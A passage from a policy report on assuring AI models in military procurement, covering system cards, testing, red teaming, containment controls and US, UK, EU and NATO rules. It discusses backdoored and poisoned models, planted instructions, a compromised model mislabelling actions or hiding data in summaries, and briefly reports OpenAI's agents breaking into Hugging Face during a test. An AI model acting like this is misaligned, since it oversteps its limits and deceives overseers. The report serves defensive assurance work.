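| Outputs only | Accuracy on the buyer's own tasks, refusals, and how easily planted instructions mislead the model | Whether an untried trigger exists, and whether the supplier will run the same version tomorrow |
| Weights as well | The file's fingerprint, traces of its base model, and the results of backdoor scanners and internal monitors | Where the training data came from, and whether the model has a well-hidden backdoor |
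| Training records and staff as well | Which data and base model the developer used, who could change them, and what its own testers found | Whether the records are complete and true, and whether someone poisoned a few of the billions of web pages |

A buyer that sees only outputs can still notice when a supplier swaps the model, by sending the same few hundred questions every day and watching for a sudden change in the answers. A buyer that has the weights can run experiments that few suppliers would allow on a shared service, such as setting the clock two years ahead or trying millions of possible triggers. Training records can help explain a fault, for example by showing that someone replaced the fine-tuning file the evening before the final run.

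Suppliers seldom want to show outsiders everything. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) describes some compromises. The buyer's staff can visit the supplier or talk to employees there who hold a security clearance. A supplier can also open its model to an auditor through a trusted third party, an arrangement called escrow. The auditor could then run the buyer's tests without giving the buyer the model's weights. The buyer would still need proof that the supplier runs the same weights in service.

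### A system card for British national security

Powell and Oswald, writing for a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities in 2023. They propose that the buyer and supplier together fill in a "system card", a form for collecting evidence about a complete system instead of a single model.

| Part | What it covers | Who fills it in |
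|---|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, suppliers, main concerns and next review | The security agency |
| Mission and legal compliance | Users and permitted uses, legal powers, and whether a method without AI would do | The security agency |
| Supply chain | Every organisation involved, and the origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models | Agency and supplier |
| Performance and security | Accuracy on the agency's own tasks, adversarial tests, security standards and known remaining risks | Agency and supplier |
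| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy | Agency and supplier |
| Continuing requirements | Staff training, monitoring, and dates for updates and reviews | Mainly the agency |

The people who fill in the card cannot also assess it. If a supplier withholds details of its training data, the agency can try to require disclosure in the contract. If that fails, the agency has to complete the entry as far as it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

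Powell and Oswald leave open whether a defence buyer should treat a supplier's refusal to reveal its data sources as a warning sign. Rejecting every supplier that refuses would probably exclude most leading models. It makes more sense for the buyer to restrict what it uses such a model for. A model card with fixed headings at least makes the omission visible, whereas OpenAI's long, free-form card for GPT-4 made it hard for non-specialists to see what was missing.

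The security part of the card is the weakest. One official told the researchers that the field needed "way, way more research", and many of the relevant standards were still drafts. An agency could therefore fill in every entry for a model with a backdoor. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can turn into rubber-stamping, and they illustrate their card only with hypothetical cases.

### The Pentagon's guide

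The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) organises tasks by stage, from design to disposal, instead of by subject. At the design stage, teams tell suppliers which standards to meet, trace the origin of data and begin a data security plan. During development, they control who can change the training data, scan the software, fix serious flaws and test the model again in case the fixes changed its behaviour.

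Before deployment, an authorising official reviews the evidence. Once the system is in use, teams watch for unusual behaviour, including large volumes of junk inputs meant to influence the system or make monitoring more expensive. They review the security controls at least once a year. When they retire a system, they have to account for its data, weights and test results.

The British card also asks whether an agency should use the system at all, and whether the use is legal and ethical. The American guide covers only cybersecurity and refers readers elsewhere for performance and responsible use. But the department has officially issued its guide, while the card is only a proposal. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, although organisations should use it when they update those systems or review their security each year.

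Under the guide, the servers and network need a formal authorisation to operate, but a model needs only a security assessment, which staff add to the servers' file. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one if the risk has changed.

This saves time, but a backdoored model can run on secure servers. The guide also states that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though performance should inform their decisions. If an assistant stops mentioning bridging equipment, the security staff may regard this as a performance problem, while the performance testers may not suspect an attack. One person should be responsible for checking for both poor performance and attacks.

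### Acceptance tests and retesting

An acceptance test checks a delivery against pass marks the buyer set beforehand. A general-purpose product may do badly at the buyer's task, so Powell and Oswald expect agencies to run their own tests as well as read the supplier's. The hypothetical army should score its assistant separately for each language, subject and type of report. It should also withhold some test questions from the contractor, who might otherwise train the model on them.

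The same questions are useful after an update. Suppose the old version handles 470 of 500 test reports correctly and the new version handles 475. It may have corrected 25 old errors and made 20 new ones. If 12 of the new errors concern bridges, officers planning a river crossing are worse off. Testers should therefore read each new error instead of comparing overall scores.

Buyers should also run the old version through the same test twice, because a model's answers vary at random. If the second run has 15 errors that the first did not, 20 new errors after an update are not surprising, though 12 on one subject would be.

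New weights require the full test. After a smaller change, such as a new library, filter or document index, an overnight run of 50 questions may be enough. These tests are unlikely to find a backdoor unless the questions happen to include its trigger.

### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, testers attack a system as an enemy would. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that people who test generative AI have narrowed this to searching for flaws in models, and neglect how models, users and their surroundings affect one another.

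A broader test of the army's assistant would start with its suppliers. The red team could put a false report in the document store, hide an instruction in a captured letter, and ask a cooperative contractor employee to alter the fine-tuning data. The team would record whether each attack changed the assistant's answers, whether anyone noticed, and how long that took.

*AI Integrity* points out that ordinary security testers usually lack experience of attacks on machine learning, while specialists in those attacks may not know how a foreign intelligence service operates. It recommends that the US government form teams with both kinds of expertise and start by testing one or two companies that volunteer. It offers no method for testing a company's defences against poisoned pre-training data.

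A red team could also measure how well the army's inspectors find backdoors. It would fine-tune 20 copies of a model to give each a different harmless backdoor, mix them with clean copies and give them to the inspectors. If the inspectors found 14 of the 20, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. An enemy might hide a backdoor better than the red team did, so the catch rate for real attacks could be lower.

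The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, is building a red team for AI in battlefield systems. According to *SABER*, DARPA's web page on the programme, the security risks of these systems in operation "remain largely unknown" because researchers have usually tested attacks under controlled conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine several attacks to cause real harm.

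In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian described a plan for four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles and then a similar round with drones. He wants testers to consider the sensors, data links and surroundings as well as the model.

No results from SABER appear to be public yet. The defence company BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under the programme, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract worth $4 million, and field tests are still to come. Armies may not learn much about chatbots from the results, because SABER concentrates on older kinds of machine learning, such as those that steer a vehicle.

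### Limiting what a bad model can do

No test can prove that a model is sound, so engineers should design the system so that a bad model does little damage. Most of the methods for doing this are older than generative AI, and many are on DoD's list of security controls.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access its work requires. The assistant should search only documents that the officer asking is allowed to read. Limiting the search doesn't restrict access to what the model learned in fine-tuning, because every user shares the same weights, so the army should fine-tune the model only on reports that all its users are allowed to read.

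Separating networks limits where a compromised model can send data. DoD's list includes blocking any connection that staff have not approved. The army could also bring in outside reports through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction, so the assistant could not send anything out over that link. The assistant's summaries could still carry hidden information.

If an assistant can take actions, people should confirm the ones that are hard to undo, such as sending a document to an ally. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message from the command itself, because a compromised model that writes the message can describe a movement order as a weather report.

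Staff also need to be able to roll back to an earlier version, restoring the matching prompts, libraries and document index along with the weights. DoD's list includes both keeping earlier configurations and removing old software versions. A team can do both by moving the old version from the live server to separate storage. Rollback works only if the fault arrived with the update. A backdoor in the base model, for example, is probably in the previous version too.

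DoD's list assigns contingency plans, training and exercises to the servers and network, but not to the model. Those plans cover events such as a power cut. An army also needs a plan for when every machine works normally but staff no longer trust the model's answers.

### When two models fail together

An army can compare the answers of two models, but this helps only if they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each model misses 4% of important reports. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given report is

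0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, or about one in 600.

If the second model misses 30% of the reports that the first one missed, the chance is

0.04 × 0.30 = 1.2%, or about one in 80.

Models from different vendors can share mistakes for several reasons. Their developers may have trained them on the same web crawl, including the same poisoned pages. Two models may descend from the same open-weight model, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. If they search the same document store, they may also retrieve the same false report.

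The army can measure part of this problem by giving both models 1,000 reports that analysts have marked as important. If each model misses 40, they should miss about two of the same reports by chance. If they share 12 misses, the second model adds less protection than it seems to. The test cannot rule out a shared backdoor, because both models may work well until the trigger appears. To judge that risk, the army needs to know where the models came from, which the supply-chain part of the system card is meant to show.

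A check that doesn't use a model may be more independent than a second model. A keyword search is cruder, but poisoned training data can't affect it. An officer who phones the unit that filed a report relies on neither the model nor the document store.

The US Air Force has worked to make AI applications easier to swap. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes an exercise in which competing companies' applications ran through a government-owned program called an orchestrator. The exercise tested how people and AI work together. It did not test how well the arrangement resists attack. Because the applications share the orchestrator, an attacker who compromised it might reach all of them.

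### Who can do the checking

A full review needs people who understand machine learning, security, law and the military task. Powell and Oswald heard repeatedly that British national security bodies do not have enough of them. One industry interviewee called ignorance in the defence and security sector "the single biggest limiting factor" in buying effective systems. Industry may have a commercial interest in saying this, but an academic also thought that government buyers lacked the necessary qualifications.

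Interviewees doubted that review boards had the capacity to examine every system. Board members may also be reluctant to approve one that none of them fully understands.

Buyers could get some help with assurance from the market, but it was disorganised. Large suppliers such as Palantir and Microsoft had each developed their own assurance methods, and some practitioners found academic frameworks too theoretical. The work assurance requires also favours large companies over start-ups. Powell and Oswald suggest borrowing experts from industry and from what is now the AI Security Institute. An expert on loan from a supplier shouldn't assess that supplier's products.

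Powell and Oswald give no figures for the size of the defence assurance market or the number of qualified reviewers. Their interviews took place before most government staff had used a chatbot at work, so the need for reviewers has probably grown since.

### Whether assurance takes too long

Military procurement is already slow, and Powell and Oswald accept that assurance could slow it further. Delays can keep useful tools out of service. An American officer told CBS News (2026) that staff at African Lion 2026, a multinational exercise in Morocco, used Maven to make a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target. This is one officer's account of one decision, at an event where companies were showing their products. It doesn't establish whether the faster decision was as good, or how much of the time saved was due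 to a language model.

Assurance can also save time. DoD encourages organisations to reuse one another's test evidence if they check that it fits the new use. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, an office that already had a set of acceptance tests and a second approved model would have had less to do. Neither Powell and Oswald nor DoD measures how much time assurance takes or saves, so neither side of this argument has good data.

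Controls outside the model, such as limits on its permissions and network connections, cause less delay than testing because they can stay the same when the buyer changes models. If the leading supplier changes every few weeks, as the Pentagon's research chief says, a buyer that relies only on tests will always be testing. An army in a hurry could therefore use a lightly tested model for routine work where it can read little and change nothing. Because these limits don't prevent wrong answers, the army could require much longer tests before anyone uses the model to nominate targets.

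### A plan for the intelligence assistant

Suppose the army uses its contractor's quarterly versions and rents a second model from another developer to summarise the same reports. The figures below are examples that the army would adjust with experience.

| When | What the army does | What makes it stop |
|---|---|---|
| On delivery | Checks the signatures, then scans the model on an isolated machine | An unexplained file or a scanner alarm |
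| Week 1 | Runs 500 test reports through the old and new versions, including 100 the contractor has never seen | More than 5% wrong, or several new errors on one subject |
| Week 2 | Has a red team try false reports, hidden instructions and future dates | An attempt to use a blocked connection, or an attack that nobody notices |
| Week 3 | Runs the new version beside the old one, but shows its answers only to testers | Differences that the testers cannot explain |
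| On the switch | Requires two officers to approve it, and stores the complete old version | Either officer refuses |
| Every day afterwards | Lists the reports that only one of the two models used, for analysts to read | Repeated omissions on one subject |

An analyst who reads 15 reports an hour can check a daily list of 30 in two hours. The duty officer should have the authority to switch the assistant off without asking the contractor, because the contractor has a reason to call a problem minor.

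The response depends on the suspected cause. If the trouble began with the new version, staff return to the old one. If the base model may be at fault, they switch to the rented model. A false report in the document store affects both models, so staff must find and delete it before they trust either. If nobody can identify the cause, analysts work by hand.

Reading a day's 1,000 reports at 15 an hour takes about 67 hours, or a day's work for nine analysts. A headquarters with three analysts can read only 360, so it should decide in advance which units and subjects come first. The staff should practise reading the reports themselves one day a month, while the assistant processes the same reports out of their sight. Comparing the two sets of summaries the next morning would also give the army another chance to find anything the assistant has been leaving out.

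## Laws, contract terms and international proposals

The army's plan for its assistant works only if the contractor hands over records, reports faults and accepts tests that could lose it the contract. Few contractors will do this unless a law or a contract requires it. The United States has detailed plans for such requirements in military AI, but most are unfinished.

### Section 1513

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework covers a system's source code, weights, development methods and training data, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It also covers the software used to test whether a system is trustworthy, which is sensible because an attacker who altered that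 software could make a bad model pass.

The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of models and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reports. The list does not include the risk that a supplier restricts or withdraws its model, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The secretary could add this risk, because the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

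Requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The strictest requirements must provide about as much protection as the government gives its national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command.

To make the framework binding, the secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for Pentagon contracts, or take similar action. Where feasible, the framework should extend existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for contractors. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, so suppliers can oppose almost any requirement by arguing that it would slow their work.

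The duties apply to organisations that have an agreement with the department and develop, deploy, store or host AI under it. The volunteers who maintain a software library have no such agreement, and neither does the developer of an open-weight model that a contractor downloads. The department can cover their work only indirectly, by holding the contractor responsible for the outside software and models it uses.

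Congress set no deadline for the framework. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) says that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and was not finalised until autumn 2025. The secretary did have to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* says the date has passed but does not say whether Congress received the update. By late November the department did not appear to have published a framework, although it may have shared a draft with the defence committees.

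### The certification it is meant to extend

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether US defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers. A contractor that holds "controlled unclassified information", such as certain technical drawings, must apply 110 security controls published by the US standards institute, NIST. In the programme's first phase, most contractors assess themselves. In the second, due to start on 10 November 2026, many would have needed an outside assessor's approval to win a contract.

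The department suspended the second phase on 13 July. According to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), contractors must still apply the 110 controls, submit their own scores and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In September the department told its contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from open tenders and existing contracts. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department can still carry out its own evaluations.

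The department's main reason for the pause was cost. It cited official estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. If the two estimates describe similar companies, most of the money goes on security work and paperwork rather than the outside assessor, so about two-thirds of the cost remains during the pause.

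Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who ordered the pause, said that compliance "doesn't equal security" because it shows a company's condition at one point in time. This is a fair criticism of outside assessments, but a self-assessment has the same weakness, and the company also has an interest in scoring itself well.

The government can punish false scores under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. In November 2026 two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million. The Justice Department alleged that they had claimed payment between 2018 and 2024 despite missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unsuitable cloud provider, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The department did not allege that anyone had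 stolen data. Such penalties encourage honesty, but this settlement came more than eight years after the alleged failures began.

CMMC also has a more basic limit as a template for AI security, because its 110 controls are meant to protect the confidentiality of information. A company could meet all of them and still deliver a model with a backdoor, so the section 1513 framework would have to add its own checks on training data and weights.

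### The Senate bill on large AI contractors

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Its main duties would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, and the defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

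| What the company reports | When |
|---|---|
| Security practices, and who has access to the weights and training | Regularly, with a certificate at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate |
| National security incidents, such as the theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | Within seven days of discovering that the problem is material |

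Reportable behaviour includes evading safeguards and taking unprompted autonomous actions. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test would probably have qualified. But the seven-day period starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that is slow to do so has longer to report.

The threshold would limit the burden to companies that can afford it, but it would leave out many of the places where attacks start. LiteLLM's maintainers and a small fine-tuning contractor would not have to report anything. The threshold may also be hard to apply to contracts that set a maximum value. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were each worth "up to" $200 million, and a company might receive much less.

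The bill also provides for voluntary guidance, which might resemble the guidance in a similar proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Guidance under that amendment would cover staff vetting, access controls, auditing and the detection of unusual activity, and would identify the jobs and systems that need most protection. The amendment explicitly does not require contractors to adopt any of these measures.

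Technical checks are least likely to catch insiders, so vetting and access controls are a reasonable priority. Both should apply to everyone with access to the model weights, including Americans, since they can also take bribes. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals.

Fox also describes Banks's reporting requirement as part of the annual defence bill, which is probably the requirement's best route into law. The House passed its version of the bill in July 2026, but the Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed the same month. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a compromise by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and work starts again under Democratic committee chairs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

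In May, a House subcommittee proposed a complementary programme in which the Department of Defense itself would record, analyse and fix AI incidents, with provisions for protected disclosures (*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, 2026). The department needs reports from both suppliers and soldiers, because suppliers know about stolen model weights and failed tests, but a soldier is more likely to notice that an AI-generated summary left out a bridge.

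### Contract clauses

Government buyers can also set contract terms without waiting for Congress. A new clause for language models from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the clause requires notice of model changes and security incidents, and covers the return and deletion of data. Contractors must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data.

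Under the GSA clause, a contractor remains responsible even if it resells a model that another company controls. This gives the government one company to hold to account, but a small reseller may not be able to make a large developer disclose every change. The clause covers GSA's purchases, not the Pentagon's own contracts. A defence ministry could still adopt a similar clause, because an army needs to know when a model has changed in order to retest it.

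In October the Pentagon issued its own contract language for AI to enforce President Trump's order against "woke" models. Officials can require documentation of a model and, depending on the risk, information about its training, safeguards and test results. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer from a model.

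These terms are meant to detect political bias rather than sabotage, but security staff could use the same documents. Fifteen business days would be far too long for an army that suspected a backdoor during an operation. The guidance is still evidence that the Pentagon can demand information about training.

### Guidance without legal force

Agencies from eight countries issued joint guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026, but they cannot require anyone to follow it. New Zealand's NCSC "encourages" organisations to combine the guidance's measures with ordinary security practice, but no inspector checks whether they do. Several of the same agencies also issued advisory guidance on AI agents in 2026.

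A buyer can give the joint guidance legal force by writing it into a contract. A clause that requires an AI bill of materials with every delivery, and allows the buyer to withhold payment if it is missing, would be much easier to enforce than a clause that requires the supplier to "follow the joint guidance". The guidance contains many measures, and organisations can choose among them. Because it has international backing, a supplier that sells to several allies could prepare one set of evidence for all of them.

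### Britain, the European Union and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It binds the ministry's staff and applies to suppliers through their contracts. Defence Standard 05-138 sets four levels of security controls for suppliers, depending on the risk in each contract. Like CMMC, it deals mainly with the supplier's own organisation and computers.

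Britain's voluntary code of practice for AI security, published in January 2025, asks developers to secure their supply chains and to document their data, models and prompts. Much of this information would also go into the system card proposed for British national security bodies.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who buys it. A translation system sold to both armies and hospitals comes under the Act, and so does a military system that police later use against ordinary crime.

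The Act also applies to military suppliers' civilian business. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An army that uses the same model benefits from these safeguards, but it cannot count on them for a version that the developer trains only for military use.

SAFE, an EU programme of up to €150 billion in defence loans, may affect suppliers more directly. For certain advanced products, including AI, contractors must be able to decide on design changes without restrictions from countries outside the programme or companies based there. A European targeting system that depended on a model hosted by an American company might fail this test, while one that used an open-weight model on European servers would be more likely to pass. SAFE therefore addresses dependence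 on foreign suppliers, which section 1513 does not mention.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI, including traceability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. The principles place no direct duties on companies. NATO has more influence over companies as a customer, because it can set terms in contracts such as the one it signed with Palantir in 2025 for its own version of the Maven Smart System.

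### What officials in five regions asked for

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested what governments would demand from suppliers if they had to choose. It facilitated five regional consultations in 2025, before a February 2026 international summit in Spain on responsible military AI. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) describes an exercise in which state delegations and selected outsiders played officials in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy an electronic warfare system, a surveillance swarm and software to support commanders' decisions.

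UNIDIR asked participants to vote for three of ten possible measures for each purchase. The table shows the main results for the decision-support software, the purchase closest to an intelligence assistant, as percentages of the votes in each region.

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
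| Independent outside review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Access to training data and test records | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Digital forensics after incidents | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Supplier responsible for lasting reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Supplier discloses new vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
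| Backdoor for the supplier to monitor the system | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Support for regular legal reviews was similar across regions. The regions disagreed most about who should maintain the system and who should review it. Some participants in West Asia and the Middle East linked their wish to control maintenance to the region's government-run research and to fears of outside interference. Europeans and North Americans were more open to outside reviewers. Others worried that reviewers would leak secrets, and suggested vetting them thoroughly or having another government body do the reviews.

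Many of the participants who wanted to take over maintenance said their countries lacked the staff to do it. A contractual right to retrain a model would be of little use to them without money for engineers or help from an ally. Participants also warned that buyers in poorer countries may have no effective way to pursue a foreign supplier after a failure unless the contract assigns liability.

Hardly anyone wanted the supplier to have a backdoor, even for finding vulnerabilities. That caution makes sense, because an intruder who broke into the supplier could use it too.

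The votes are more useful for showing these disagreements than for ranking the measures. The percentages suggest that few people voted in some regions. All the Latin American figures are multiples of one vote in 27, which means about nine people with three votes each. A single vote there moved a result by almost four points. The African figures fit 129 votes, or about 43 people. The full column for Europe and North America adds up to only 93%, so it probably contains an error. Afina warns against treating the results as the regions' official positions.

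### Who pays and who checks

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who bears the cost | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 framework | Poisoned data, tampering, theft and insiders | Contractors, and the Pentagon through higher prices | Undecided, perhaps through CMMC |
| CMMC | Theft of information from contractors | Contractors, especially small ones | Self-assessment, government evaluations and fraud cases |
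| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Insiders, stolen weights and hidden misbehaviour | The largest AI contractors | The company's own certificate every 90 days |
| GSA clause | Unannounced changes and incidents | The contractor, even when it resells another company's model | Supplier statements and existing audits |
| Joint guidance | Attacks on any of the six components | Whoever chooses to follow it | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
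| JSP 936 | Unreliable or unlawful military AI | The British ministry and its suppliers | The ministry's own reviews |
| EU AI Act | Poor security in powerful general-purpose models | Model developers | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| SAFE conditions | Foreign control over a product's design | Manufacturers that must replace foreign parts | The government that borrows the money |

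Most of these checks depend partly on what the supplier reports. A supplier that lies may face a penalty later, but an army needs to know about a compromised model before using it. Contracts should therefore also give the buyer access to evidence such as training records, and the right to run its own tests.

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. The head of a five-person firm told Congress on 18 November that preparing for and passing an outside CMMC assessment would cost the firm just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A certificate lasts three years, so this comes to about $67,000 a year, which is under 7% of a $1 million annual contract but a third of a $200,000 one. If small suppliers leave the market as a result, the army will depend more on a few large ones.

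Better marking of sensitive information would mean fewer companies have to pay. Witnesses said unclear markings make firms protect whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department has begun to respond, with its CMMC task force proposing several short- and medium-term steps in October.

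Two witnesses also suggested secure online workspaces, so that suppliers would not each have to build their own. The hypothetical army's contractor could use one to fine-tune the assistant on the army's servers. The army would pay for the workspace, but the old intelligence reports would stay on those servers, and the army could itself record which data and base model went into each version.

### Classified systems and stretched agencies

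CMMC does not cover classified networks, where contractors follow separate and often stricter rules. Trump's order on biased models also allows exceptions for national security systems. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public list of a targeting system's components would help an attacker. But secrecy keeps out most of the researchers who might find a fault, and leaves legislators dependent on what the department tells them. Inspectors with security clearances could report to a parliamentary committee in private, as some of UNIDIR's participants suggested for outside reviews.

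Governments also need enough people to read the reports and carry out the inspections. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Military contractors rely on its warnings about flaws that attackers are exploiting, although it does not inspect them. In November 2026 Trump made Davies acting national cyber director, and it was unclear whether she would also keep her Pentagon job, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. Her move could delay the reform of CMMC, and with it any AI requirements the Pentagon plans to add.
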